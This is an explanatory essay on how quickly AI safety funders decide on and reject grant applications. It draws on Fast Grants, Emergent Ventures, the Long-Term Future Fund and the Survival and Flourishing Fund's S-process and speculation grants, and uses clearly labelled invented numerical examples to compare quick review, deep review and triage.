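# Fast decisions and fast rejections in AI safety grantmaking

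## What is the norm, and what did Fast Grants and Emergent Ventures show?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Outside companies and universities, much of this work depends on a few philanthropic funders, whose applicants have often waited months for an answer. Some funders and grantees think these waits are a mistake, and that grantmakers should decide within days or weeks and reject applicants as soon as they know they won't fund them.

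A funder can accept either of these claims without the other. Quick decisions would cover every application, including the hard ones. An early no, a rejection sent as soon as the funder knows it is very unlikely to fund the application, concerns only the weak or ill-fitting ones. A funder might take four months over a proposal for a new research institute and still reject the hopeless applications in the first week. Another might answer every applicant on day thirty, which is quick by the standards of philanthropy but leaves some people waiting weeks for a rejection the funder decided on in ten minutes.

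"Slow" can describe either decision time or evaluation time. Decision time is the time from submitting an application to receiving a yes or a no. It includes evaluation time, which is the hours a grantmaker spends working on the application, and queue time, when nobody is working on it. If a decision takes 90 days and a grantmaker works on the application for six hours, nearly all of the 90 days is queue time. The funder could remove most of that time without thinking any less about the project, so people who want faster decisions may not disagree with people who want careful evaluation.

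Five AI safety funders come up repeatedly in this debate. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly smaller grants, many of them to individuals, and has relied heavily on part-time fund managers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It distributes the money through the S-process, in which several recommenders value each application and an algorithm divides the money. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme from the team behind the web forum LessWrong, aimed to answer applicants quickly. Manifund is a platform that gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants on their own judgment.

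### Fast Grants

The best-known trial of fast grantmaking took place outside AI, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, started Fast Grants in April 2020 with the economist Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021) write in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* that they had found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could redirect even their existing grants to the new virus. They modelled Fast Grants on the National Defense Research Committee of the Second World War, whose director recalled that it could review a project within a week and have work under way soon afterwards.

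Scientists applied to Fast Grants with a form that took less than 30 minutes to fill in. They could ask for between $10,000 and $500,000, and were to get a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days later. According to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to be principal investigators at academic institutions (scientists who run their own labs or research programmes) and already be working on a project that could help within six months. The founders expected a few hundred applications but got about 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in total.

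Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the Fast Grants applications. Piper (2020), in *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours*, reported that Silvana Konermann, a Stanford biochemist, led the group and Cowen made the final decisions. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but it was enough for one or two of them to think the project very much worth funding. Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, calls this a champion process, as opposed to a consensus one, and finds it common among funders of early, risky research.

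Collison and colleagues write that the first round of grants went out within 48 hours, but Piper reported two weeks after launch that the very first grants took five days because the reviewers wanted a sense of how strong the average application was. Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, describes a Toronto paediatrician who applied on 6 April, was approved on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. The ten days to approval were five times the advertised figure, but a small fraction of the 200 to 600 days that the founders cite for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. For the second call, in July 2020, Fast Grants moved to a 14-day limit, on the grounds that the obvious projects were already under way and that deeper analysis of the rest would now often be worthwhile.

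The founders also estimate that each reviewer put in perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That makes 400 to 800 hours for some 6,000 applications, or roughly four to eight minutes of reviewing per application, though the successful ones must have had more. A successful NIH application typically goes through 10 to 20 scientists and officials. Even if all twenty spent a full working day on it, most of those 200 to 600 days would still be queue time. Fast Grants cut both queue time and evaluation time, so a slower funder can't tell from its record which cut helped.

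The initial $12 million ran out almost at once. By 21 April the programme had made 67 awards and closed to new applications. Piper puts the share of applicants who won at under 1 percent, although 67 out of 4,000 is nearer 2 percent. In June Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reported 127 awards worth about $21 million. According to Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, the founders eventually raised over $50 million and had distributed all of it to more than 260 projects by January 2022. On those totals, about 4 percent of applications succeeded and the other 96 percent received a fast rejection.

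### What the grantees said

In 2021 the founders surveyed their grantees. Of those who answered, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Collison and colleagues do not report the response rate or the number of respondents, though that number cannot have been large because there were only about 260 grants.

The survey is decent evidence that good scientists were short of money in the spring of 2020. Many of the recipients worked at top-twenty universities and had little or no other funding for the project when they applied. This surprised the founders, who had expected such people to have plenty. The survey is much weaker evidence about speed. Grantees have good reason to praise a funder who may give again, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the grant. The survey also doesn't separate the effect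 of speed from the effect of money. A scientist who says "this would not have happened without the grant" might have said the same of a grant that took four months to arrive. The 32% figure is more relevant to speed, since those grantees believed they would have done the work anyway, only later, but even they were comparing a grant with no grant.

Collison told Piper that the median application was "super strong", so hundreds of rejected proposals must have been about as good as the ones that won. The founders could have used those applicants as a comparison group, asking them a year later whether and when they had found the money elsewhere. That would have given a fair estimate of what a Fast Grant added. To learn how much haste hurt their decisions, the founders could also have given a sample of applications a second, longer review and counted how many decisions changed. They doubt that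 many would have, but they didn't test this.

They think it quite possible that most of the 64% would have raised the money eventually, and their best guess is that Fast Grants brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. They also say it did not change the vaccine timeline.

SalivaDirect, the example Collison and colleagues return to, shows how hard it is to know what would have happened without Fast Grants. A team at Yale developed this coronavirus test in 2020, using saliva in place of a nasal swab. Collison and colleagues say the team could not get timely money from its own School of Public Health. *Scalable solutions for global health* (Wyllie, Choate and colleagues, 2024), written partly by the test's developers, reports a network of more than 200 laboratories and over 6.5 million tests by May 2024. But the National Basketball Association and its players' union also funded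 the work, as George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020) acknowledges. *Collaborating in the Time of COVID-19*, a review of pandemic partnerships, names only the league and the union as funders. Cowen describes the Fast Grant as early support. The most likely reading is that it let the team start sooner and richer backers followed. In a pandemic, starting some weeks sooner mattered a good deal.

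### The objections to hurried review

Scientists objected while the programme was still running. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and advocacy groups, cites an October 2020 Washington Post article in which researchers, including infectious-disease specialists, doubted that such hasty peer review could produce well-constructed studies. Piper raises a related worry that reviewers with no time to study a proposal will fall back on reputation, which will put less established researchers at a disadvantage. The list of winners gives this some support, since a large fraction of the grants went to the most prestigious universities even though Fast Grants did not score applicants on their institution.

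Konermann answered that the process was rigorous peer review, "just accelerated". Piper also defends the process, but concedes the point about depth. According to Piper, studies of ordinary grant review find that above a certain level of quality, reviewers hardly agree on which proposals are best, and their scores barely predict how often the resulting research is cited. If so, a funder should separate the decent proposals from the bad ones and stop there. But only funded research can be cited, so the weak correlation doesn't show how well careful reviewers screen out bad projects, which Piper agrees is worth doing.

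The founders wrote that they had made an "unapologetic effort" to find promising projects quickly, giving up some perfection and fairness to do so. That may suit private donors better than public ones. The economist John Cochrane (2021) found the Fast Grants structure interesting, but asked whether government agencies had really just failed to think of it, since anyone handing out taxpayers' money has to guard against fraud and favouritism. Hsu, a co-founder, is on Fast Grants' own list of recipients, for work on COVID-19 biomarkers at Berkeley. Nothing suggests that the grant was improper, but a public agency would want a paper trail in such a case. Public bodies can still move quickly where their rules allow it. Congress requires the NIH to seek peer review for most of its funding decisions, as the Institute for Progress' *How the NSF moved faster than the NIH* explains, while the National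 Science Foundation (NSF) can decide some grants internally. The NSF's rapid-response programme, which needs no outside review, grew from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020, by Asparouhova's figures.

The philosophers of science Holmes and Rubin (2022) make a broader criticism in *Not so fast with fast funding*. They accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic, but oppose making it a new standard. They argue that doing so would make science less transparent and equitable, and would probably not bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency. They disagree with the founders less than the title implies. Cowen told Piper that perhaps 5 or 10 percent of scientific grantmaking should work this way, "or maybe more", and Collison and colleagues do not claim that 48 hours is right in all circumstances.

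### Emergent Ventures

Fast Grants borrowed much of its grantmaking system from Emergent Ventures, which Cowen launched in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Emergent Ventures backs unusual people and projects in almost any field. It was not a response to an emergency, and it has no panel. In *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment*, Cowen (2018) told donors they could think of it as a bet on "my own personal judgment".

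Emergent Ventures applicants write at most 1,500 words. Cowen reads every application, consults outside referees on unfamiliar subjects, and decides alone. Winners have to do little beyond writing a report of a page or two about a year later. Cowen wrote in the launch post only that most applications "will be processed promptly", and the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far* quotes him as trying to respond in a timely manner. Neither gives a number of days, and there is no published decision time to check, so people who cite Emergent Ventures as proof that grants can be fast are relying on its reputation.

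Rejections are brief. In a questionnaire for economists looking for funding, Cowen wrote that rejected applicants get no feedback because there are too many proposals, but that they may always submit a revised or entirely different one. Some have been personally encouraged to reapply. Many slower funders have been reluctant to skip explanations, even though writing them takes time and can delay rejections.

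One person's attention also limits the size of Emergent Ventures. Cowen told the Mercatus Center that the programme could not grow tenfold in this form, and hoped instead that other people would start their own versions. Emergent Ventures and Fast Grants were both quick partly because they limited the number of applications. Emergent Ventures does not advertise for this reason, while Fast Grants set narrow eligibility rules and then closed its form within a week.

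### What carries over to AI safety

The link to AI safety is fairly direct. Asparouhova's survey of new science funders lists Fast Grants alongside SFF's speculation grants, which one person with a budget can approve alone, and the Future Fund's regranting programme. The Future Fund was a large AI safety donor until its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in 2022.

Several features of the Fast Grants design would also work outside a pandemic. An AI safety fund can use a short form, set a binding deadline for both rejections and awards, have several people read in parallel, and let one reviewer's enthusiasm be enough to fund a proposal. It also doesn't need a large full-time staff. Apart from its reviewers, Fast Grants ran on four part-timers, who each worked a few hours a week after the initial setup. It is less clear whether a fund could keep up this pace all year. British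 public funders who aimed for decisions in 10 to 15 days during the pandemic reported in The BMJ that their staff were under considerable strain and their reviewers were increasingly fatigued.

The biggest difference between Fast Grants and AI safety funds is in their applicants. Everyone eligible for a Fast Grant already ran a research programme at an academic institution, so a hiring committee, and usually earlier funders, had spent years judging that person's competence. The eight minutes of review added to that earlier vetting. Many applicants to AI safety funds are newcomers or want to found an organisation, and the funder may be the first institution to assess them closely. Quick review works better for researchers the grantmaker already knows. There are a fair number of those in such a small field, but relying on personal acquaintance brings back the worry about favouritism.

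Fast Grants could also find out fairly soon how it was doing. It asked for projects that could help within six months, and a saliva test can be checked directly against a swab. A grant for a theory of how AI systems form goals, or for training new policy researchers, may give no clear result for years, so a funder that decides too hastily could keep making the same mistake for a long time. AI safety funders also have to argue about how much harm a month's delay does, whereas in April 2020 the emergency had already convinced people that days mattered.

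## Why would a funder decide quickly and reject early?

A funder that spends longer evaluating applications should back fewer bad projects and miss fewer good ones. But good projects lose value while they wait because, for example, a founder takes another job or a policy debate ends before the research on it has begun. Longer evaluation is worthwhile only if the better decisions outweigh that loss.

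### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fund receives 100 applications, 20 good and 80 bad. Each good project it funds adds 10 units of value, and each bad one subtracts 1. With quick review, the fund supports 16 good projects and 12 bad ones, for a total of 160 − 12 = 148 units. With deep review, it supports 18 good projects and 4 bad ones, which would total 180 − 4 = 176 units if the deeper review took no extra time.

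Now suppose deep review takes three months longer, and a good project loses a fixed share, r, of its remaining value each month. Deep review is worth 180(1 − r)³ − 4, which is more than 148 only if r is below about 5.5 percent. At 5.5 percent a month, a project loses about half its value in a year.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a bad grant does. If each one does 5 units of harm instead of 1, quick review is worth only 100, and deep review is better as long as good projects lose less than about 12.6 percent a month. A bad grant can easily do more harm than wasting the money, for example if a weak team's presence in a niche keeps a stronger team away.

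The result also depends on the three months, most of which may be time spent in a queue. If the same deep review took only two weeks longer than the quick one, good projects would have to lose almost 29 percent of their value per month before quick review was better (again counting each bad grant as a loss of 1). So the example supports shortening queues more than it supports reading less carefully.

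Nobody seems to have measured r for AI safety projects, and it must vary a lot. EA Funds, the effective altruism organisation that ran LTFF, argued in 2026 that some opportunistic projects might not happen without quick money, and that applicants who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. In those cases the value disappears on the day the applicant accepts the other offer, rather than shrinking gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for SFF, thinks short AI timelines (the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon) make waiting more harmful for everyone. But a tenured professor who wants money for a theory project may lose very little by waiting until spring.

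### Why triage can beat both

Triage is a quick first pass that settles the clear cases and sends the rest to longer review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first pass funds 12 good projects and 1 bad one at once, and rejects 60 bad ones and 1 good one. The other 26 applications go to the three-month review, which funds 5 of the 7 good ones and 3 of the 19 bad ones. The fund ends up with 17 good projects and 4 bad ones, slightly worse than deep review of everything, but 12 of the 17 start immediately. These are the totals when a bad grant costs 1 unit:

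| Value a good project loses per month | Quick review | Deep review | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 148 | 176 | 166 |
| 5% | 148 | 150 | 159 |
| 10% | 148 | 127 | 152 |
| 15% | 148 | 107 | 147 |

Triage is the best of the three policies whenever good projects lose between about 2.6 and 13.8 percent a month. The table probably understates triage's advantage, since reviewers with 26 applications to study instead of 100 should need less than three months. But the example assumes a very reliable first pass, with only two mistakes in 74 decisions.

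### The value of an early no

The table leaves out the people the fund rejects, who make up at least 72 of the 100 applicants under every policy. Their projects count as zero whether the answer comes in the first week or the fourth month, though the date can matter a great deal to the applicants.

Suppose an applicant has enough money to last four months. If a rejection comes at the end of week one, about 16 weeks remain. The applicant can spend two weeks improving the proposal, send it to a second funder that takes two months to answer, and still have about five weeks to look for a job if the second funder also says no. If the first rejection comes at the end of month three, only about four weeks remain, and the second funder would answer a month after the money ran out. The applicant can then do little except look for a job or ask for help from someone who already knows the work.

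Applicants can protect themselves by applying to several funders at once, but this works badly if one funder waits to see what another decides. Applicants outside AI safety also face long waits. The Bush Foundation's *Respond to applicants quickly* describes waiting applicants as stuck in an "unproductive holding pattern", and reports that 30 percent of applicants to one of its 2023 programmes waited more than six weeks for a first response.

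Rejecting an application early takes the funder little work, because it has already made the decision and only has to send it. Waiting helps the funder only if something might still change that decision, such as a large donation that lets it fund more projects. This is a reason to delay rejecting near misses, but not applications it would reject with any budget.

### Why many rejections are cheap to reach

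Linch Zhang became a part-time guest manager at LTFF in January 2022. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Zhang "would not be surprised" if the fund rejected more than half of its applications without serious consideration because they had no plausible story of how they would improve the long-term future. When LTFF rejected a project after considering it seriously, it was usually because the managers didn't think the applicant was the right person for it.

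Zhang also argues that grantmakers shouldn't spend long on most other applications. They will fund the good ones and reject the bad ones even if they study them for another ten hours. Further study of a marginal project is worthwhile if the project might be either very valuable or very harmful and more work would show which. But most marginal projects are only slightly above or below the bar, so a mistake about them matters little. Zhang guesses that more investigation would rarely change the decision, and thinks the time is better spent finding excellent projects that nobody has proposed yet.

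If that is right, few of the 26 applications in the triage example deserve three months of attention. But Zhang had been in the job for about four months then, and credits most of these lessons to senior colleagues and abstract reasoning. Zhang also gives no figures from LTFF's records.

### The risk to unusual projects

A hurried reader can mistake an unfamiliar idea for a bad one. An application for a standard research fellowship is easy to judge in ten minutes because the reader has seen thirty others. A proposal for a new kind of institution, written by someone outside the usual circles, may seem implausible only because its reasoning is new to the reader.

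The worked example doesn't show this risk because every good project in it is worth 10 units. Zhang stresses that the best grants are much better than the marginal ones, even when judged in advance, and quotes another grantmaker who estimates that the top tenth are at least ten times as valuable per dollar as the bottom tenth. If the one good project that triage wrongly rejected was worth 100 units, and deep review would have caught the mistake, the loss would be larger than the gap between any two policies in the table.

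Zhang says another grantmaker would probably fund the best projects if the first one missed them. This holds only if the second grantmaker judges projects differently. When a commenter asked how often grantmakers agree, Zhang replied that those at LTFF usually did, partly because the fund tends to select people who reason in similar ways. An unusual project could therefore fail several quick readings for the same reason. The commenter suggested having several grantmakers independently assess a random sample of applications to see how often a strong project looks marginal to someone. Until a fund has done that, it would be safer to reject early only those applications with an obvious defect, and to let any reader who likes a strange proposal send it on for longer review.

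### Should a rejection come with reasons?

Zhang enjoys giving feedback, but concludes that detailed feedback to rejected applicants is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. A few quick remarks are unlikely to improve someone's plans and can easily do damage, because people take a funder's opinion too seriously. Good feedback takes careful reading and several calls, and even then seldom turns a rejected project into an excellent one. Grantmakers could use those hours to make more grants, or make them sooner.

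The main reply in the comments under the post is that feedback can be useful without transforming anyone's plans. In a young field where nobody is sure what works, a grantmaker who has read a proposal closely knows things that the applicant doesn't, and even a short remark will inform the applicant's later choices. Another commenter proposed a list of standard reasons for rejection, such as that the project might do harm, that the application was confusing, or that another funder was better placed to judge it. A third had spent about 50 hours on proposals, received about four rejections without feedback, and was about to apply again. Knowing the reasons might have led this applicant to submit a better application or none, and either would have saved the grantmakers time.

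Someone else pointed out that a sentence explaining a rejection is quick to write but takes longer to word safely, since applicants may take offence and complain about the grantmaker for years. Zhang added that the most common true reason would be doubts about the person, which is the hardest to put politely.

Zhang's argument is convincing about long letters and follow-up calls, but much weaker against a single standard sentence, which takes almost no effort when the reason is impersonal. An applicant told "this is outside our scope" will act quite differently from one told "this was close, please reapply." Silence also misleads people who never applied. Zhang complains of hearing that LTFF doesn't fund a certain field or country, when it had only failed to find a strong applicant there. JJ Hepburn, a former LTFF grantee, describes how a funder turns down one project because it hopes for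 a better version, and the person who could have built that version hears of the rejection and gives up. A fund that wants to give reasons can send the rejection first and the reasons later.

### "Certainty is more important than speed"

Hepburn disagrees with the usual demand for faster decisions. He ran AI Safety Support (AISS), which helped people enter the field, and he thinks applicants suffer more from not knowing when an answer will come than from the length of the wait. He thinks it is worse for a funder to promise a decision in 30 days and take 35 than to promise one in 90 days and take 85. He thinks publishing average response times makes things even worse, because an applicant who has waited five days longer than the average doesn't know whether to send a reminder or whether the answer will come tomorrow or in another two months.

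According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, AISS had received $200,000 each from SFF and the Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds by July 2022. The Future Fund collapsed that November. In the comments on his post *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn writes that AISS ran out of money while waiting for a decision from LTFF. He lost sleep over it and worried about seeming pushy to the person who would decide whether he kept his job. By the time AISS closed, in July 2023, he no longer wanted the grant, because he couldn't face applying again when it ran out.

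A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that a shortage of money had kept LTFF from deciding. LTFF would already have rejected AISS if the application had been below its normal bar. Some weeks earlier, a donor who could have funded AISS for a year had held back because LTFF still hadn't decided. The donor assumed that LTFF had money and so must have a private concern about the project.

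An early rejection would not have helped AISS, since LTFF did not want to reject it. A two-line email saying "you are above our usual bar, but we can't afford you at present" might have helped, because Hepburn could have shown it to the donor. He says that better communication would have been an easier improvement than faster decisions.

His general claim is harder to accept. An applicant with a four-month runway has 85 days left after the late answer on day 35, but only 35 after the on-time one on day 85. If good projects lose 5.5 percent of their value a month, they lose about 9 percent over the extra 50 days. Some people would accept that loss for a date they could rely on, particularly if they have savings or another job, but someone about to miss a rent payment would not. As for how many people uncertainty drives away, Hepburn knows of several who got LTFF grants and then chose not to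 reapply. He admits that he has heard more bad stories since announcing the closure, and says people rarely tell them in public.

### Fixed rounds and urgent grants

Hepburn proposes that every funder set a hard due date for its decisions, one that is "embarrassingly achievable", and replace rolling applications with fixed rounds. Under his proposal, a fund opens to applicants and donors on the same day and closes to both on day 90, so it knows its budget and can rank applications against each other. It then has no reason to delay a yes in case more money arrives, or to reject a decent project in case a better one arrives next week. Afterwards, the fund publishes how much applicants requested and how much it gave, so donors can see the shortfall.

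If a funder won't commit to a decision date, Hepburn would set one himself and withdraw his application the day after it passed. That would end the uncertainty, and it might free other donors who were waiting for the first funder's decision. But the applicant gives up a chance of funding that takes no effort to keep. If many people did this, the fund would probably lose its strongest applicants first, because they have the best alternatives.

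Oliver Habryka replied to Hepburn in late 2024 that a fair share of the best grants only work if the funder decides very quickly (*All of Habryka [Deactivated]'s Comments + Replies*). He added that applications vary so much in difficulty that, when a fund reviews them in rounds, the easy ones wait for no reason and the fund has to reject promising ones it hasn't had time to understand. EA Funds listed Habryka as an LTFF fund manager in 2021, and his team also ran Lightspeed Grants, so he was well placed to know, though he gave no examples or numbers.

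Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF from February 2021, supports him on this point. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she describes moving the fund from three rounds a year to rolling applications, and guesses that this greatly increased its impact by bringing in projects that other funders couldn't take. With three rounds a year, an applicant who just misses a deadline waits four months for the next one.

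Hepburn granted that people sometimes need money fast and that he had been glad of it himself. He proposed separate funds for separate needs, because a funder that uses a single form for every kind of applicant can't promise anyone a specific date. The Long-Term Future Fund tried something close to this in its last years. In December 2024 it announced a trial return to rounds, partly to give applicants "predictable response timelines", and kept a separate route for urgent cases. Applications were due by 15 February and answers by 31 March. Someone who applied on the day of the announcement might have waited 101 days, compared with 44 days for someone who applied on the last day.

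The round also made it uncertain when people could apply. When a reader of *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) asked when the next round would be, the fund replied that it wasn't sure, but probably the following quarter. An applicant who missed the deadline then didn't know when they could apply or when they would get a decision.

The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026 to replace LTFF, has gone back to taking applications at any time. It aims to answer "quickly and reliably" and promises to report its actual response times each quarter, but it won't publish target times until it is confident of meeting them. The quarterly figures will let donors judge the fund, but by Hepburn's reasoning they won't help waiting applicants, who need a date for their own application.

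## How do fast AI safety funds work, and what did Zvi Mowshowitz report from inside one?

Most AI safety funders that answer within days or weeks let one person approve a grant without a committee. SFF makes such grants alongside the S-process, which takes months. Mowshowitz has been an S-process recommender four times since 2021, and his frank accounts of it include an argument for deciding quickly as well as a good deal of evidence against rushing.

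### How the S-process divides the money

Recommenders in the S-process estimate how much good each successive dollar given to an applicant would do, rather than voting on applicants. The first $50,000 might pay a founder's salary and do a lot of good, while the next $50,000 might pay for an office and do less. The funders decide how much money each recommender will direct. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), an algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 from one recommender's budget to the applicant where that person thinks it would do the most good, given what applicants have already received from all recommenders. It stops when the budgets are empty.

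In an invented round, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $35,000 each. For simplicity, each dollar an applicant receives is equally valuable up to a limit and worthless after that.

| Applicant | Most it can use | Value per dollar (Ana) | Value per dollar (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | $30,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Policy institute | $40,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Theory project | $20,000 | 0 | 9 |

For the first twenty turns, Ana gives to the training course and Ben gives to the theory project, until it has all it can use. Both then prefer the training course and fill it in five more turns each. They give their last $10,000 each to the policy institute. The theory project gets its full $20,000 even though Ana thought it worthless. If the fund had ranked applicants by their average score, the theory project would have come last and received nothing, because the other two could have used all $70,000.

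The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders in its 2024 round: six on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three, including Mowshowitz, on a Freedom Track. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 organisations, about two thirds of which got money from only one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $54,000, all from the Freedom Track. SFF doesn't publish what each recommender gave, so outsiders can't tell how often a single enthusiast was responsible for a grant.

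SFF also added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's valuations. It directed about 9 percent of the recommended money in 2024. Based on figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it directed about 16 percent of the $63.13 million in the 2026 Main Round, so broad approval now influences somewhat more of the funding.

The reading and discussion before the algorithm runs take most of the time. Applications for the 2026 Main Round closed on 22 April and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, 161 days later.

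### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has speculation grants for applicants who can't wait that long. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget of typically $400,000. An applicant can be approved within a week, but SFF sets no deadline. Applicants still have to fill in the full form, because the next S-process round evaluates every speculation grant afterward.

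If that round recommends $120,000 for an organisation that already has $50,000 from a speculator, the organisation gets the other $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the organisation keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more.

The later evaluation also changes the speculator's budget. In SFF's own example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant and has $150,000 left. Based on the recommenders' valuations, the grant was worth $33,000, measured against the best dollar spent in the round. Tallinn pays back three dollars for each dollar of value, so the speculator gains $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If the recommenders had thought the grant worthless, the budget would have stayed at $150,000. Speculators therefore gain influence by predicting what the recommenders will like, which may not always be what does the most good.

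Speculation grants also act as a filter. In 2024 an application needed at least $10,000 from speculators to enter the main round, unless a recommender asked to see it. Mowshowitz says this greatly raised the average quality of the applications he had to read. Of the 80 organisations listed that year, 21 had a speculation grant of exactly $10,000, which suggests that speculators often gave money to get an application into the main round.

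Under this threshold, an application fails if 40 people do nothing, so nobody has to decide against it or write to the applicant. The filter saves the recommenders' time, but it doesn't give applicants an early no. Speculators can wait until two weeks after the round's deadline, and sometimes longer, to compare applications, so someone who applies two months before the deadline might wait more than ten weeks before silence amounts to a rejection.

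It also depends heavily on who the speculators are. Nine organisations on the 2024 list have no speculation grant beside their names, so presumably a recommender asked for them. The Fairness Track backed eight of the nine and gave them about $1.87 million of its $2.26 million. Without that exception, most of what the track's three recommenders wanted to fund would have dropped out before they saw it. This doesn't prove the speculators chose badly, since the Fairness Track had different priorities from the other tracks, but applicants with little support from the speculators had good reason to worry.

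### The unilateralist's curse

When many people can each act alone, the person with the highest opinion of a project decides whether it goes ahead, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of 40 speculators has a 2 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 55 percent. SFF expects speculators to tell each other about their decisions, which gives the others a chance to object, but each can still fund a project despite objections.

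The S-process has the same weakness. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz complained that six recommenders could easily fund a project the group thought very harmful, because the algorithm didn't distinguish mediocre projects from terrible ones. In the example above, Ben's theory project would get its $20,000 even if Ana thought it dangerous. The AI Objectives Institute received a grant in 2021 despite strong objections from Mowshowitz, who considered its agenda political and harmful. One of its co-founders replied that the institute had probably explained itself badly and was trying to avoid a political agenda. In 2024 the institute received another $538,000, none of it from the Main or Freedom Tracks. It is unclear whether SFF repeated a mistake or kept one critic from blocking a good project.

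Mowshowitz thinks people are generally too reluctant to act, and would rather let them do more without permission than require agreement. He proposed letting recommenders enter negative values for projects they think harmful, making those values visible, and letting the other recommenders decide how much weight to give them. This seems better than a veto, because 40 people who all had to agree would reject almost anything unusual.

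A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of speculation grants raised a concern about the incentives. If a grant can't receive a negative value in the later evaluation, a speculator loses no more budget for a disastrous grant than for a useless one. A speculator who wants a bigger budget might then back a dangerous project that has a 10 percent chance of looking brilliant by the next round.

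This would be a bad bet in SFF's example, where speculators get back three dollars per dollar of value. A $50,000 grant with a 10 percent chance of being valued in full would return $15,000 on average. But Tallinn sets a total sum for repaying speculators and SFF divides it in proportion to value, so the commenter is right about the extreme case, in which a grant valued far above all the others would take most of the money. SFF's main protection is reputation, since it warns that a poor evaluation can harm both the speculator and the grantee.

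In 2026 SFF invited nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was disputed. Such a review takes some time but can catch mistakes before the main money is paid, though it can't recover a speculation grant. Manifund reports that when SFF withdrew one recommendation in October 2026 over the recipient's public statements, SFF had already paid out an earlier speculation grant.

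### What Mowshowitz saw from the inside

In 2021 Mowshowitz and his fellow recommenders allocated $9.6 million. He thought there was too much money for the number of good projects, and that recommenders had too little time to examine them. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with "remarkably little backing those decisions up". Recommenders relied on what they had already heard about an organisation. Usually only one of them investigated it, and not for many hours. Mowshowitz lost his notes on one applicant and later worried that he had wrongly turned it down because of other people's impressions.

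More time might have changed at least one large grant. Mowshowitz thinks the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on feeding people after a nuclear war, probably got substantially less money because it had not corrected an error in its estimate of how likely such a war was, even after someone pointed it out. After the round, he spent several hours on the phone with ALLFED's Dave Denkenberger and concluded that ALLFED had not understood the error. ALLFED then made a correction that satisfied him.

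These passages are evidence against faster grantmaking if faster means less evaluation. Mowshowitz wanted to hire people to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began, look more closely at those likely to receive large grants, check facts and arrange calls. That would add hours of work but wouldn't necessarily add many days, because several of them could work at once.

His 2021 account also supports the case for early rejections, though he didn't draw that conclusion. He was grateful when a hopeless application was obviously so, because he could dismiss it at once. SFF could have sent those applicants rejections within days.

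By 2024 more than 100 applications had passed the filter, several times as many as in 2021, and Mowshowitz had no more time than before. About $1 million depended on his decisions. He compares the work to "blitz chess". He read most applications once, looked at a few of the links, judged them unlikely to reach his bar and moved on. Even promising applicants mostly got only 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with him.

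Mowshowitz was most confident when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He admits that this made his own decisions favour insiders, and he apologises to applicants whose projects he might have backed if he'd had longer to investigate. Critics had the same worry about Fast Grants.

He makes his main argument for speed in the same post. In 2021 he was comfortable holding money back for better opportunities. By 2024 he thought very powerful AI might arrive soon, and that regulation and many technical choices would soon be settled, so donors should "spend much more aggressively". This is a claim about how long donors should keep their money. It implies that delays in a queue are more harmful, but a donor could follow the advice by putting twice as much money through the same slow process.

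Mowshowitz made his most explicit complaint about slowness after his fourth round, writing in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that things "continue to move relatively slowly" while events speed up. In the same passage, he also complains of being "starved for time" to evaluate applications. More than 200 had passed the filter, and SFF expected each recommender to spend 30 hours on the round. He spent more, as he always has.

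Thirty hours across 200 applications gives each recommender nine minutes per application, including meetings. Across all twelve recommenders, SFF planned for less than two hours of attention per application in a round that took 161 days, so applicants waited a long time for a brief review. Mowshowitz blames some of this on procedure, since recommenders had to return to every application several times with little benefit. He doesn't ask for a fixed decision deadline or early rejections in any of these accounts.

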